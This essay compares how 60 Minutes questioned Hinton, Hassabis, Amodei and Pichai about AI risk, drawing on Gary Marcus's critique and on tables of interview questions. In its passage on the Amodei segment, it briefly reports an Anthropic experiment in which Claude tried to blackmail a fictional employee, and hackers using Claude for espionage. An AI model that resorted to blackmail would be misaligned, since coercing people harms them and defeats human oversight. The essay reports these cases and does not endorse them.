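Gary Marcus thought Pelley had been much too easy on Hinton, with "way too many softballs" and "essentially zero effort to press him on any of his alleged facts". He said he could not imagine a political interview this soft. Marcus set out his objections by adding himself to the transcript as a third speaker who questions Hinton.

Several of these objections are sound. Hinton said that AI systems had experiences "in the same sense as people do", and in his next answer said that they were probably not conscious. Pelley then asked whether the systems would be conscious in future, without asking how both statements could be true.

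Pelley also showed GPT-4 solving a riddle without showing it fail at anything. Marcus mentions a chatbot that had recently claimed two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks, and another that invented a vote to replace the Speaker of the House. When Hinton praised AI's skill at reading medical images, Pelley could have brought up Hinton's 2016 prediction that it would soon replace radiologists, but didn't.

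Asking Bard for a story was also a poor test. CBS gave it six words about a pair of unworn baby shoes to work from. Marcus pointed out that those words are a famous very short story, sometimes attributed to Ernest Hemingway and mentioned millions of times online. He was slightly unfair to criticise Pelley for not checking whether Bard's story was original, because Pelley was marvelling at the plot Bard had added. But Bard had very probably learned from many discussions of the six words, so viewers could not tell how much of the plot it had invented. Two years later, Pelley had Astra make up a story about one of Edward Hopper's best-known paintings, a test with the same weakness.

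Marcus is not a neutral judge, since he says that he and Hinton have disagreed for thirty years about how intelligent AI is, and he wanted the programme to include his side. He also praised Hinton's courage and agreed that nobody could guarantee safety. But the transcript supports his main point. The only sceptical view of what chatbots understand is one that Hinton describes in order to reject it. Pelley mentioned Yann LeCun, who rejects Hinton's fears, only as a fellow prizewinner.

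This criticism changes how to interpret the count of questions. "The risks are what?" is an easy question for Hinton, since he had come to talk about the risks. It would have been harder for him to answer a question about his evidence. For Hassabis, questions about cures are easy, and the hard ones are why he is building something he fears and what his company has done about the danger.

Pelley's seven questions about danger therefore show what he wanted Hinton to talk about, but they don't show that he was tough on Hinton. If he also didn't challenge Hassabis's claims about disease, he treated the two men the same way, letting each make the case he had come to make.

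### How others questioned Hassabis

Other interviewers have asked Hassabis about danger, some of them more insistently than anything in the accounts of Pelley's segment.

| Interviewer | What the interviewer asked |
|---|---|
| Amna Nawaz, PBS, October 2024 | Whether he shared Hinton's worry that AI might take control |
| Billy Perrigo, TIME (print), April 2025 | Whether AI would seek power and deceive people; what the worst case was; whether he had compromised over military use |
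| Lex Fridman, podcast, July 2025 | How likely he thought disaster was |
| Emily Chang, Bloomberg, January 2026 | Whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies joined |

Nawaz put Hinton's warning to Hassabis. Because Hinton had won a Nobel Prize the same week, his warning was harder to dismiss than a reporter's own worry. But she saved it for her last question, so Hassabis could reply that his view was more moderate without having to explain what he meant.

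Perrigo was the most persistent interviewer. When he asked about the worst case, Hassabis first named two categories of danger without giving an example. Hassabis gave his example about toxins only after Perrigo rejected that answer.

Perrigo's question about military use, by contrast, concerned a promise that Google had already dropped. A guest can answer a question about the distant future with optimism, but he has to explain a broken promise or deny that it was broken. Hassabis denied it and gave reasons that readers could judge.

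Print made it easier to ask the same question more than once. Perrigo had room for a long conversation, and TIME condensed it afterwards, which tends to remove pleasantries and leave the sharper exchanges. A 14-minute television segment that also covers a life story and a robot demonstration leaves less time to repeat a question. It can still be done on television, as when Pelley asked Hinton three follow-up questions about a takeover.

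Chang asked Hassabis to assume that the other companies would pause too, which ruled out his most likely objection and got a clear answer. Hassabis then made the condition stricter, and it would have been useful to ask him which companies he meant.

Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both ran frontier labs, were the two guests at a Davos session the same week. Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether people would get through this period "without destroying ourselves". The World Economic Forum opened its podcast of the session with that exchange, before its presenter had asked what AGI was. CBS had given Hinton almost the same opening.

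Interviewers ask Hassabis about catastrophe, but they have been less willing to ask him to answer for his own company's actions. In these exchanges about AI's dangers, only Perrigo confronted him with something Google had done.

### Amodei on the same programme

*60 Minutes* aired a segment on Dario Amodei in November 2025, seven months after its segment on Hassabis. Like Hassabis, Amodei runs a frontier AI lab and expects AI to cure diseases. If the programme generally treated people who build AI gently, it should have treated him gently too.

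The segment on Amodei was mainly about danger, judging from the summary in Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. It covered his forecast that AI might push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. It showed the team that tests whether Anthropic's model, Claude, could help someone make weapons. It also described hackers who had used Claude for espionage, and an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional employee.

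The programme also addressed Amodei's own position, including critics who call him an alarmist and suspect that his concern for safety is a way of promoting the company. It discussed how a handful of unelected people are making decisions that will affect everyone, which Amodei said made him uncomfortable. Pelley's line about holding the cards invited discussion of the same issue.

The YouTube descriptions differ in the same way. CBS wrote that Amodei was warning about AI "while also racing against competitors to develop advanced AI". Hassabis's position contains the same contradiction, since he also warns about AI while building it, but in its description of the DeepMind segment, 60 Minutes wrote that researchers are chasing AGI and mentioned no worry about it.

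Video Highlight's summary lists the segment's topics but not the interviewer's questions. It shows that the segment gave a lot of time to danger and to criticism of Amodei, but not how firmly anyone pressed him. The segment may also have flattered Anthropic, which had run the blackmail experiment itself, because a lab that exposes its model's faults on television looks honest.

In April 2023, Pelley had asked another AI builder, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, whether society was prepared for what was coming, a question similar to the one that began Hinton's interview (CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). CBS was more favourable to Google in its narration, which placed the company "somewhere in the optimistic middle" of the debate and said it was introducing AI in steps so that civilisation could get used to it (CBS News, *The AI revolution*). CBS was describing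 Google in its own voice much as a company might describe itself.

### Why the segments differ

The occasion for each interview probably explains much of the difference. Hinton had left Google five months earlier and was in the news for his warning, so a programme about him was bound to be about danger. Pelley interviewed Hassabis again after Hassabis had received a Nobel Prize and a knighthood, and viewers would expect to hear what he won the prize for.

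Access may also have affected the interviews. Few people could use Astra in April 2025, and Google decided which of them could film it. Producers who hope to return have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and filming demonstrations leaves less time for questions. But Anthropic also opened its offices to the programme, and CBS got footage about blackmail and weapons. What a company chooses to show may matter more than access itself.

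The year of each interview may also explain the difference. In 2023 chatbots were new, and hundreds of experts had just signed a statement about extinction. By 2025 companies were selling AI assistants to the public, and reporters had more products to write about. This could explain the question Pelley asked Pichai, but not the segment about Amodei, which CBS broadcast in the same year as the one about Hassabis.

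Hinton and Amodei also usually start with what might go wrong, while Hassabis starts with science, as he did in his first words on the programme, and gets to the risks later. A producer who follows each guest's lead will therefore make three different films without favouring anyone.

CBS's titles give a rough test of these explanations, because the programme has made segments about several builders.

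| Segment | Guest runs an AI company or lab | CBS filmed there | Recent prize | CBS titles that suggest danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 of 2 |
| Hinton, October 2023 | No | No | No | 3 of 4 |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| Amodei, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 of 1 |

The titles for Google and Amodei mention danger, so neither running an AI company nor letting CBS film is enough to keep it out. The prize sets Hassabis apart in this table and could explain the difference, as could his habit of starting with benefits. But a single segment without danger in its titles is very little evidence, and one more title about Hassabis could have changed the result.

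Pelley's two segments alone cannot show whether he questioned the men differently because one had left industry and the other had not. The year, the occasion, the setting and the guest's message also differed, and any one of these could account for the whole contrast.

Chance could also produce a large difference. Suppose Pelley treats all guests alike, and each of his questions has a one in three chance of being about danger, which was the share in Hinton's segment. If he asks another guest 15 questions, between two and eight of them (13 to 53%) will be about danger roughly 95% of the time. Real interviews probably vary more, because questions about danger come in runs, as they did in Hinton's segment.

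Two days after the broadcast, Hassabis posted that he had had "a really great chat" with Pelley. This suggests that he did not feel ambushed, though television guests often thank their hosts. CBS's uncut recordings of both interviews would be much better evidence, since they would show whether Pelley asked Hassabis why he was building something he feared, and whether he asked Hinton about his regrets.
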